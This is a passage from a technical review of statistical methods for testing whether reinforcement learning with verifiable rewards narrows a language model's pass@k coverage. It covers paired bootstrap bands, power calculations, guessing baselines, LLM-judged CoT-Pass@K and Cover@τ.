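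Separate error bars also ignore that both models attempt the same problems, so they overstate the uncertainty in the gap between the models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the differences between models problem by problem, with their standard errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the benefit on the 164 problems of HumanEval. If two models each solve about half the problems, their separate scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

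Error bars across training seeds indicate whether another training run would give a similar result. Yang's test can't show this because it compares a single trained model with its base. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times, using different random seeds. At k = 256 the trained models averaged 68.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the base model scored 69.1%. On a plot, the base model sits just above the trained models' one-standard-deviation band, but a 95% confidence interval for the average of such runs stretches from 66.7% to 69.9%, which includes the base model's score. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of test problems, and the base model has no error bar.

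### The paired test

Yang's test uses the difference curve D(k), which is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. Suppose each model makes 128 attempts at each of two problems. On problem A, the base model succeeds 32 times and the trained model 96 times, so the difference is +0.5 at k = 1 and zero at k = 128. On problem B, the base model succeeds twice and the trained model never does, so the difference is −0.016 at k = 1, −0.75 at k = 64 and −1 at k = 128. The trained model's lead at small k therefore comes from problems like A, and it falls behind at larger k because of problems like B.

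The procedure has six steps:

1. For each problem and each k, estimate both models' pass@k with the unbiased estimator and subtract the base model's value from the trained model's.
2. Average these differences over the m problems to estimate D(k). The standard error at each k is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √m.
3. Draw one random number per problem from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply the problem's deviation from the average by that number, using the same number at every k. Averaging the results over the problems gives a simulated error curve.
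4. Divide the simulated error at each k by the standard error there, and record the largest absolute value anywhere on the curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times (Yang used 4,000) and find the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below. Draw a band from c standard errors below the estimated D(k) to c above it.
6. Call the crossing supported if the whole band is above zero at some k and the whole band is below zero at a larger k.

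This is a bootstrap, a method that uses the data to simulate how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. It suits pass@k because each problem gets one random multiplier, which applies at every k. A large multiplier increases the problem's influence along the whole curve, so the simulated errors have the same correlations across k as the real ones.

The resulting band is simultaneous, meaning it has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at every k at once. In one of Yang's comparisons, with k running from 1 to 128, c was about 2.55. An error bar for a single k uses 1.96, and a Bonferroni correction for 128 tests, which ignores their correlations, would need about 3.55. Ignoring the correlations therefore makes real differences harder to detect. In simulations of one model pair, the shared multipliers detected a real loss 22% of the time and a Bonferroni correction only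 11%.

The band also gives a range for the k at which the trained model first falls behind. If the band stays above zero up to k = 10 and first drops wholly below zero at k = 61, the model first falls behind somewhere from k = 11 to k = 61. If the band never drops wholly below zero, the model could first fall behind at any k above 10, or not at all.

Yang also gives a simpler test of whether the trained model is worse at any k. It takes the lowest value of D(k), measured in standard errors, and compares it with the lowest values on simulated curves. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that low if the two models were equally good at every k. A small p-value shows that the trained model is worse at some k, but not that the curves cross, because a model that was worse at every k would also get a small p-value.

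The evidence for a crossing therefore comes in three grades:

- **Visible crossing:** the estimated D(k) goes from positive to negative, which may be chance.
- **Proven loss:** the loss test shows that the trained model is behind at some measured k.
- **Supported crossing:** the band shows both an early lead and a later loss.

Even a supported crossing doesn't mean that the base model stays ahead at larger k. Liu proves that two pass@k curves can cross as many times as the distributions of their success rates do, but no more. Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 on a third of the problems, lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01 on another third, and raises it from 0.0005 to 0.005 on the rest. The trained model leads by 12 points at k = 1, trails by 12 at k = 20 and leads by 20 at k = 1,000. Yang proves that the curves cross at most once if training raises every success rate that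 starts above some threshold and lowers every one that starts below it.

### Nine public models

Yang first tested nine public RLVR models at token limits from 3k to 16k. All attempted the same 1,000 math problems, half from MATH500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 or 256 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Token limit | Visible crossing | p-value for a loss | Range for the first loss |
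|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | k = 27 | 0.029 | 14 or later |
| ProRL-1.5B | 16k | k = 56 | 0.20 | 24 or later |
| LUFFY-1.5B | 3k | None | > 0.99 | 109 or later |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8k | None | > 0.99 | 129 or later |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8k | None | > 0.99 | 129 or later |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | k = 25 | 0.017 | 13 to 114 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | k = 34 | 0.15 | 14 or later |
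| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 8k | k = 34 | 0.050 | 16 or later |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | 8k | k = 74 | 0.41 | 30 or later |

Six of the nine pairs of curves crossed visibly, but only the crossing for the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model was supported. It passed narrowly, because the top of its band dropped below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a point. DeepScaleR had a p-value below 0.05 for a loss, but its band never fell wholly below zero.

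Testing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. If nine models had lost nothing and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still have a 37% chance of falling below 0.05. Yang therefore used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value in a group of tests to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. He grouped the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study separately from the other five models, so the thresholds were 0.0125 and 0.01. No model's p-value fell below the threshold for its group.

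These results weaken the evidence from the four SimpleRL-Zoo models, but they don't show that the crossings were false. All four crossings went in the same direction, as they would if the losses were real, but the models were tested on the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Yang also didn't reanalyse the original plots, which came from other sets of problems. The audit shows that a visible crossing on 1,000 problems, far more than most published curves use, can still be too weak to rule out chance.

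### The test at 32k tokens

Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems to avoid overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and set the token limit at 32k to reduce its effect. He chose the analysis before drawing 128 attempts per problem from each of four trained models and their two base models, distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Trained model | pass@1, base → trained | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Visible crossing | p-value for a loss | Supported crossing |
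|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | k = 22 | 0.0027 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | k = 25 | 0.0022 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% → 80% | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | None | > 0.99 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | k = 15 | 0.66 | No |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models have supported crossings, and their p-values remain significant after the correction for testing four models. DeepScaleR's first loss lies between k = 11 and k = 61, and ProRL's between k = 12 and k = 63. DeepScaleR's band shows how much less certain the crossing point is than the crossing itself:

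| k | Estimated lead | 95% simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.6 points | +6.6 to +8.6 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +0.1 to +2.0 |
| 12 | +0.8 | −0.2 to +1.7 |
| 32 | −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| 61 | −1.2 | −2.5 to −0.01 |
| 128 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 |

The crossing was supported in all 20 repetitions of the bootstrap with different random seeds, but the result depends on having enough problems. The 633 problems from OlympiadBench, the largest source, were enough to support a crossing on their own. On the 358 from Gaokao-2023-EN, the curves crossed visibly at k = 11, but the p-value for a loss was 0.12.

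Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed a supported loss. The band for AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed above zero up to k = 33, which establishes its lead that far. Its estimated lead lasted to k = 128. Skywork-OR1-7B ended level with its base model even though it ran out of tokens more often (in 7.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8%). These results don't show that larger models are immune, because the four models differ in training as well as size, and a loss could still appear beyond k = 128.

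### Power and the choice of design

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For each model pair, Yang fitted a distribution of success rates before and after training, then simulated new experiments from it to estimate the power. These estimates assume that the true loss is as large as the fitted one.

For ProRL at 16k tokens, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss and a 14% chance of supporting the crossing. ProRL's p-value of 0.20 in the audit is therefore unsurprising even if the loss is real. The 32k test supported a crossing for ProRL, though on different problems and with a longer token limit. For a loss like DeepScaleR's, that test had an 81% chance of detecting the loss and a 72% chance of supporting the crossing.

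The four GRPO models that Yang trained himself fell visibly behind their base model at large k on 1,000 problems, but the p-values were all at least 0.20, and the estimated power was at most 7%. His larger test, with 3,000 problems and k up to 4,096, supported a crossing for one model, which first fell behind the base model between k = 95 and k = 791. At k = 4,096, it trailed by only 17 of the 3,000 problems.

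A test that finds no crossing should therefore be reported with its power or, more simply, with its whole band. Arguing that training reduced coverage very little requires a band that excludes any loss larger than one would accept, and a large p-value is not enough.

Whether to add problems or attempts depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The variance of the estimated D(k) is

(1/m) × (variance of the true differences between problems + average sampling noise within a problem)

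Sampling more attempts per problem reduces only the sampling noise, while adding problems also reduces the uncertainty that comes from which problems were chosen. At large k, the loss comes from a few problems. At k = 128, DeepScaleR's two-point deficit came from 33 problems that only the base model solved and 12 that only DeepScaleR solved. Another set of 1,060 problems might contain more or fewer of each kind, and extra attempts on the original set can't show whether it would.

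Wang found that on most benchmarks, the noise from answering the same questions again exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over more attempts is an efficient way to compare pass@1. In a test for a crossing, where the choice of questions is the larger source of noise, the same approach could waste most of the compute.

The table shows the power of the loss test for four designs that each use about a million attempts across the two models. A loss counts as detected only if the p-value is below 0.01, the strictest threshold in the audit.

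| Problems | Attempts per problem, each model | Power for DeepScaleR (16k) | Power for ProRL (16k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 256 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 8,000 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

For DeepScaleR, using 4,000 problems instead of 1,000 raises the power from 0.49 to 0.88 with the same sampling budget. Using 8,000 brings no further gain, and for ProRL it makes the test almost useless. It leaves only 64 attempts per problem, and ProRL's curve doesn't fall below its base model's until about k = 56, so there is hardly any loss to detect. One should therefore choose enough attempts per problem to reach the largest k of interest, with some margin, and use the rest of the budget for more problems.

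Late, shallow crossings still take a lot of sampling to detect. Of the designs Yang considered, the smallest that gave an 80% chance of detecting ProRL's loss at the usual 0.05 threshold had 8,000 problems with 256 attempts at each. For one of his own GRPO models, the smallest had 32,000 problems.

### What a 30-problem benchmark can detect

If a benchmark the size of AIME24 were drawn at random from a pool like Yang's 1,060 problems, the standard error of DeepScaleR's difference at k = 128 would be about 3.7 points, almost twice the loss. The base model would score higher on about 50% of such tests, the two would tie on 37%, and DeepScaleR would score higher on 13%. If the models were equally good at k = 128 but their results still differed on as many problems, the base model would score higher on about 30% of the tests. A lead for the base model on one such test is therefore only weak evidence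 of a loss.

Yue and colleagues' comparison on AIME24 looks stronger, because the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19 of the same 23. Only the four problems on which the models differ help show which is ahead. If each were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the base model one time in 16, a p-value of 0.06. To get below 0.05, the base model would have to solve at least five problems that the trained model missed and miss none that it solved, a gap of at least 17 points. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats k as chosen in advance and doesn't allow for scanning the whole curve.

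With 30 problems, counting disagreements in this way is safer than using Yang's band, which relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such approximations fail with fewer than a few hundred problems, even in paired comparisons. Yang used at least 250 problems to check how often the loss test gives false alarms.

Averaging over repeated runs of the benchmark removes most of the variation between runs, but not the error that comes from having only 30 problems. Single runs on so few problems vary widely. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% across runs.

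Combining several years of a competition helps more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) pools four years of AIME, or 120 problems. That many problems would reduce the standard error for a difference like DeepScaleR's to about 1.9 points, which is still roughly as large as the loss.

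## Separating sound reasoning from lucky answers

In mathematics, pass@k usually counts an attempt as a success if its final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. A model that can't solve a problem may still reach the right answer once in several hundred attempts, so pass@k at large k can include lucky answers. If the base model gets more of these than the trained model, that alone could make its curve cross above the trained model's.

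### A guessing baseline

If a problem has M possible answers and a model picks one at random in each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^k. The table gives the values for M = 30, as in the probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, and for M = 1,000, as in AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
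| 30 | 3% | 66% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 12% | 23% | 64% |

A random guesser with 1,024 attempts per problem would get about 19 of the 30 problems on an AIME test right, as many as Yue and colleagues list for their trained 7-billion-parameter model. The model may well have reasoned its way to all 19, but that score at k = 1,024 isn't evidence of reasoning by itself.

Real guesses aren't uniform, so a model's chance of guessing correctly can be higher or lower than the uniform baseline. A model that makes the same mistake every time gives the same wrong answer every time, and more attempts don't help. But if a rough argument shows that the answer is an even number below 100, only 50 candidates remain, and 256 random guesses among them will include the right answer 99% of the time. The uniform baseline is therefore a rough guide to where luck starts to matter.

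Training can also change how a model guesses. Suppose neither model can solve 20% of the problems on a test. On each of those problems, the base model guesses evenly among 100 plausible answers, including the correct one, while the trained model repeats a single answer, which is correct for 1% of the problems. Both models have the same pass@1 on these problems, but at k = 256 the base model leads by about 18 points on the whole test from guessing alone.

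One way to estimate how often a model guesses correctly is to ask it for answers without any reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24. They treated a problem as guessable, and removed it, if the model answered it correctly in more than 0% but less than 5% of direct attempts. They kept problems that the model answered correctly more often, since these were probably easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, and the curves for the remaining 18 followed much the same pattern as the original curves. This is some evidence that guessing didn't cause the crossover, but it is limited because each remaining problem is worth 5.6 percentage points and a model may guess differently after flawed reasoning than when answering directly.

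Lucky guesses are much less likely to pass a full set of unit tests. Even if each output is only "yes" or "no", a program that answers at random passes ten tests about once in 1,000 runs, and longer outputs make success far less likely. The main risk with code is that the tests may miss a program that is wrong in a few cases.

### Reading solutions by hand

Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. They counted how many of these problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning.

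| Problem set | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, guessable problems removed | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model solved seven of the AIME24 problems, but one was excluded because its solution skipped steps, leaving it unclear whether the reasoning was sound.

"At least one" is the right standard because pass@k also needs only one success. The results show that the base model can sometimes reason its way to an answer it rarely finds, and they give no sign that it relied on luck more than the trained model did. But the AIME24 sample has only six problems. If the base model had sound solutions to only 40% of such problems, it would still have a 4% chance of doing this well.

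The readers also had to decide what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues give an example of reasoning they consider correct on a hard AIME24 problem, a solution picked from 2,048 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The model's final equation has the right form, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and its answer of 73 is correct. Readers might disagree about whether to accept this solution, because its method is valid but two of its sums are wrong.

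### CoT-Pass@K

Checking the reasoning in thousands of attempts by hand is too slow, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language model to judge the reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and the judge approves the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT). They otherwise estimate it in the same way as pass@k, so it can never be higher than pass@k.

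Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the judge. They prompted it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and then to answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and they plotted the results under three voting rules, which required at least one approval, a majority or all three.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up with the trained one on pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23 at large K, perhaps because the base model could already solve most of the problems. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to that benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, since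 DAPO's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Their examples show that lucky answers occur. One AIME 2024 problem asks how likely it is that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Qwen2.5-32B counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so its answer was right. In a tetrahedron problem, the model used a wrong volume formula, claimed to have calculated the values without showing any calculation, and gave the correct answer of 104.

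Some of these answers may come from memory rather than luck, because the model could have seen the AIME 2024 answers during pretraining. AIME 2025 came out after the base model's training cutoff, so the model could not have seen those answers in pretraining. The gap in CoT-Pass@K was larger on AIME 2025.

In the conference version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a second pair, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its distilled base model. The two models had similar CoT-Pass@K at large K on AIME 2024 and 2025. The researchers suggest that the distilled model had already learned most of the reasoning that RLVR could teach it. Only one of the two pairs they tested in mathematics therefore supports the claim that RLVR extends what a model can solve by sound reasoning.

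For code, they used ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench up to K = 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues found a crossover on the same benchmark with a different pair of models. Since guessing has little effect on LiveCodeBench scores, the two results suggest that some training runs reduce coverage and others increase it.

### Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

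RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that it does under one main assumption, which is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and s the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups of attempts, the average GRPO scores approach

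sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, sound attempts score above zero on average and flawed ones below, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

Suppose 10% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 5% of the time. The average score is +2.24 for sound attempts and −0.25 for flawed ones. But every attempt that reaches the right answer scores +2.53, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. The overall success rate is 13.5%, so training would also reinforce any faulty shortcut that worked more often than that. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers.

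They found signs of this when they repeated DAPO's training. After 400 steps, the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time, but on the median problem the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. If every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO gets no signal from that problem, so further training on it can't fix the flawed reasoning.

The theorem doesn't settle whether training adds new solutions. If s is zero, there is no sound attempt to reinforce, and if s is small but positive, training makes an existing kind of success more common. The proof is therefore compatible with the sharpening account. As Wen and colleagues point out, the theorem also covers only the training problems, so the evidence about new problems has to come from the curves.

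### How the judge's errors affect the result

Small error rates add up over many attempts. Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly but reaches the correct answer in 2% of attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 10% of those. Then 0.2% of all attempts are counted as sound, and CoT-Pass@1024 is 87%. Requiring three approvals would reduce this to 2% if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again.

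When the judge accepts unsound reasoning, CoT-Pass@K becomes more like pass@k. The base model had caught up with the trained model on pass@k, so these errors should have narrowed the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Their result is more seriously threatened if the judge rejects sound solutions by the base model. Missing steps count as errors under their prompt, and a base model may write briefer, messier solutions than a trained one. If the base model solves a problem soundly in 3 of 1,024 attempts and the judge rejects all three for skipping steps, the problem counts as unsolved.

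Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested how well judges catch errors. They took 720 correct solutions that two Qwen3.5 models gave to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made several edited copies of each. The table shows how often three judges, including the original one, approved them by majority vote.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original judge |
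|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, final answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly rejected solutions with a wrong final answer, but rejected fewer when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges were mainly checking whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

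The original judge's approval of 71% of the wrong answers wouldn't directly inflate CoT-Pass@K, because the verifier has already removed wrong answers. Its failure to notice a changed number matters more, though a single altered number in a long solution can look like a slip, and some of the changes may have fallen in lines that the rest of the argument didn't use. The judge caught much larger errors in the examples that Wen and colleagues published, such as treating every rhombus as a square. The audit shows that passing the CoT-Pass@K check doesn't guarantee that a solution is free of errors, but it doesn't show that the judge misses the gross errors typical of lucky answers.

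The judge, Qwen3.6, approved 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. As a result, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The older models may have made more mistakes in their reasoning or written in a style that the judge was less likely to approve, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations. For the newer models, which had at most nine billion parameters, the judge adds little to ordinary pass@k.

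A judge can also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, and an unfinished judgment can't count as an approval. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a Gemma 4 judge failed to finish 33% to 54% of its judgments on Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. Counting these as approvals would remove up to 93% of the measured difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 for solutions written in thinking mode. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how a judge responds to errors inserted on purpose, and reporting pass@k alongside the judged score at more than one token limit.

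Wen and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from DAPO-Qwen-32B, the fine-tuned model nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B's pass@1 on AIME. Solutions from later in the RL training were generally better training data, even those the judge had marked as flawed. The RL-trained model's solutions therefore seem better in some way that the judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't fully capture.

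*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used a similar measure. It had GPT-4o translate solutions into formal logic and classify their errors, and counted a problem as solved if at least one correct answer had error-free reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the name "CoT-Pass@1" for the share of single attempts that reach the right answer, which is ordinary pass@1. Figures under this label are therefore comparable only if each study scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

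### The same base model with a different prompt

A trained model can have a much higher CoT-Pass@K than its base model just because the prompt kept the base model from reasoning at length. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model that can write out long reasoning before it answers. They suppressed this thinking with an empty thinking block and trained the model for 100 steps. They picked 50 hard MATH problems that the base model had not solved in 64 attempts with thinking suppressed, and used Qwen3.8-27B to score 192 further attempts at each.

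| Model | Thinking | Right answer at least once | Right answer with approved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Suppressed | 48% | 16% |
| Trained | Suppressed | 64% | 52% |
| Base | Allowed | 60% | 50% |
| Trained | Allowed | 66% | 60% |

Training raised CoT-Pass@192 by 36 points when thinking was suppressed. Letting the base model think raised it by 34 points without training. When both models could think, the trained model led by ten points, or five problems, with a 95% interval from 0 to 20. A separate run, trained with thinking allowed, led the base model by two points.

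Lin and colleagues selected problems that were hard for the base model with thinking suppressed, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The base model also had twice as many tokens when it could think. The experiment used one very small model and one main training run. The result doesn't explain the gap that Wen and colleagues found, because their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has no thinking mode to switch on. But it shows that a gain in CoT-Pass@K can come from eliciting reasoning that the base model could already do.

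### How both checks can be right

The hand checks found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes, while CoT-Pass@K results suggest that many of its successes were lucky. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose it reaches the correct answer to a problem in 20 of 1,024 attempts, but only one of those 20 solutions is sound. Its pass@256 on the problem is over 99%, while its CoT-Pass@256 would be 25% with a perfect judge. A reader who checked all 20 solutions would still count the problem as soundly solved, because one sound solution is enough.

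This can't explain a gap at the right-hand end of the curve. At K = 1,024, one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is also enough for CoT-Pass@K, yet Wen and colleagues still found a gap. Other differences between the studies could account for it. On AIME24, Yue and colleagues read solutions by 7-billion-parameter models to the problems that remained after their filter for guessing, whereas Wen and colleagues used 32-billion-parameter models and kept all the problems. The larger model may also have learned more from DAPO's training than the smaller one did from the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe. And Yue and colleagues may have accepted solutions that the judge would reject, such as the one with two sums that were off by 100.

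In a direct test, people would read the 32-billion-parameter models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them. They would need to read only the solutions to problems where pass@1024 and CoT-Pass@1024 disagree. Wen and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and agreed with the judge about the errors it had found, which makes it less likely that the judge wrongly rejected many solutions.

### Cover@τ

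Another approach is to require more than one success. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. If τ is 0.2, a problem counts only if at least a fifth of the attempts are correct, whereas uniform guessing among 30 possible answers would be correct only about 3% of the time.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

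pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

To see why, take one problem with success rate p. It counts towards Cover@τ at exactly the thresholds from 0 to p. The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)^k, so integrating it over those thresholds gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, the problem's pass@k. Averaging over problems gives the formula.

At k = 1, pass@k weights every threshold equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 256, thresholds below 0.01 get 92% of the weight, so pass@256 almost entirely measures how many problems a model solves at least occasionally.

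If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. The reverse isn't true. A model that solves every problem half the time has a higher pass@k at every k above 1 than a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. But at τ = 0.8, the first model's coverage is zero and the second's is 50%.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms on five kinds of problem from OMEGA, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, and tested the resulting models on variants outside the training distribution. The table gives averages over the five kinds. KL-Cov is designed to keep the model's entropy from collapsing during training.

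| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Every trained model in the table beat the base model at both thresholds. GRPO was ahead of GSPO at 0.2 but behind it at 0.8, so the ranking of algorithms can depend on the threshold. On the probability problems, the base model had by far the highest pass@k at large k and did similarly well on Cover@τ below τ = 0.01. By τ = 0.025 its coverage had dropped sharply, so most of its lead came from problems it solved very rarely.

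Dragoi and colleagues see this as a sign that pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning. But a high threshold measures reliability, which reinforcement learning trains for, so a trained model should score well even if training added no new solutions. If the base model solves a problem by a sound argument in 5% of attempts and training raises this to 90%, Cover@0.2 counts the problem as newly solved. Results at a high threshold therefore can't show whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't.

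Cover@τ doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound either, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. A model can meet even a high threshold if it has memorized the answer or uses a faulty method that happens to work.

A threshold just above the guessing rate is more useful for studying reach. On AIME, a uniform guesser is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, τ = 0.01 requires 11 correct answers, and the guesser has about a 1 in 100 million chance of getting that many on a given problem. A sound solution that appears in 2% of attempts would usually pass. Choosing a threshold is harder when there are only 30 possible answers, because it has to be well above 3%.

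The number of attempts limits how low the threshold τ can usefully be set. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that if τ is no larger than one divided by the number of attempts, a single correct answer is enough to count a problem as covered. With 20 attempts and τ = 0.05, the estimate of Cover@τ is the share of problems solved at least once, so it doesn't protect against lucky answers.

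### Capping k

The simplest way to limit lucky answers is to stop the curve at a small k. At k = 32, uniform guessing solves only 3% of AIME problems, but it solves 66% on a test with 30 possible answers per problem, so a cap that suits one test can be useless for another. To keep uniform guessing below 5%, k can be at most 51 for AIME and only 1 for the test with 30 possible answers.

A cap on k also excludes rare but sound solutions. If a model finds a valid argument in 0.5% of attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 15% at k = 32 and 72% at k = 256. A base model is most likely to overtake its trained version on such problems, so a plot that ends at k = 32 can miss a real loss of coverage.

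Capping k at 32 makes sense for someone who can run only 32 attempts per problem, but it can't support a claim that training left coverage intact. Zhou recommends reporting k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 instead. Plotting the guessing baseline on the same graph shows where luck could matter without dropping the points above k = 32.

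## Finding which problems were gained and which were lost

A pass@k curve averages over the whole test, so finding which problems were gained and which were lost in training means going back to the attempts used to compute it. Two papers from 2026 did this and explained the losses differently. Zhou argues that some solutions are too rare for training to reward, while Yang finds that trained models repeat the same wrong answer to a small share of problems.

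### Counting gains and losses

When k equals n, the number of attempts drawn, a problem's estimated pass@k is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. A problem that both models solved, or that neither solved, adds nothing to the difference between them. A newly solved problem, which only the trained model solved, adds 1. A locked problem, which only the base model solved, subtracts 1. The difference curve therefore ends at

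D(n) = (newly solved problems − locked problems) / all problems

The table applies this to the four models that Yang tested at 32k tokens and to mathematics results from *The Invisible Leash*, which tested two of the same models with far more attempts.

| Trained model | Source | n | Problems | Newly solved | Locked | D(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Yang | 128 | 1,060 | 12 | 33 | −2.0 points |
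| ProRL-1.5B | Yang | 128 | 1,060 | 11 | 33 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | Yang | 128 | 1,060 | 22 | 14 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Yang | 128 | 1,060 | 21 | 22 | −0.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | *The Invisible Leash* | 4,096 or 8,192 | 1,547 | 5 | 9 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | *The Invisible Leash* | 4,096 or 8,192 | 1,547 | 2 | 34 | −2.1 |

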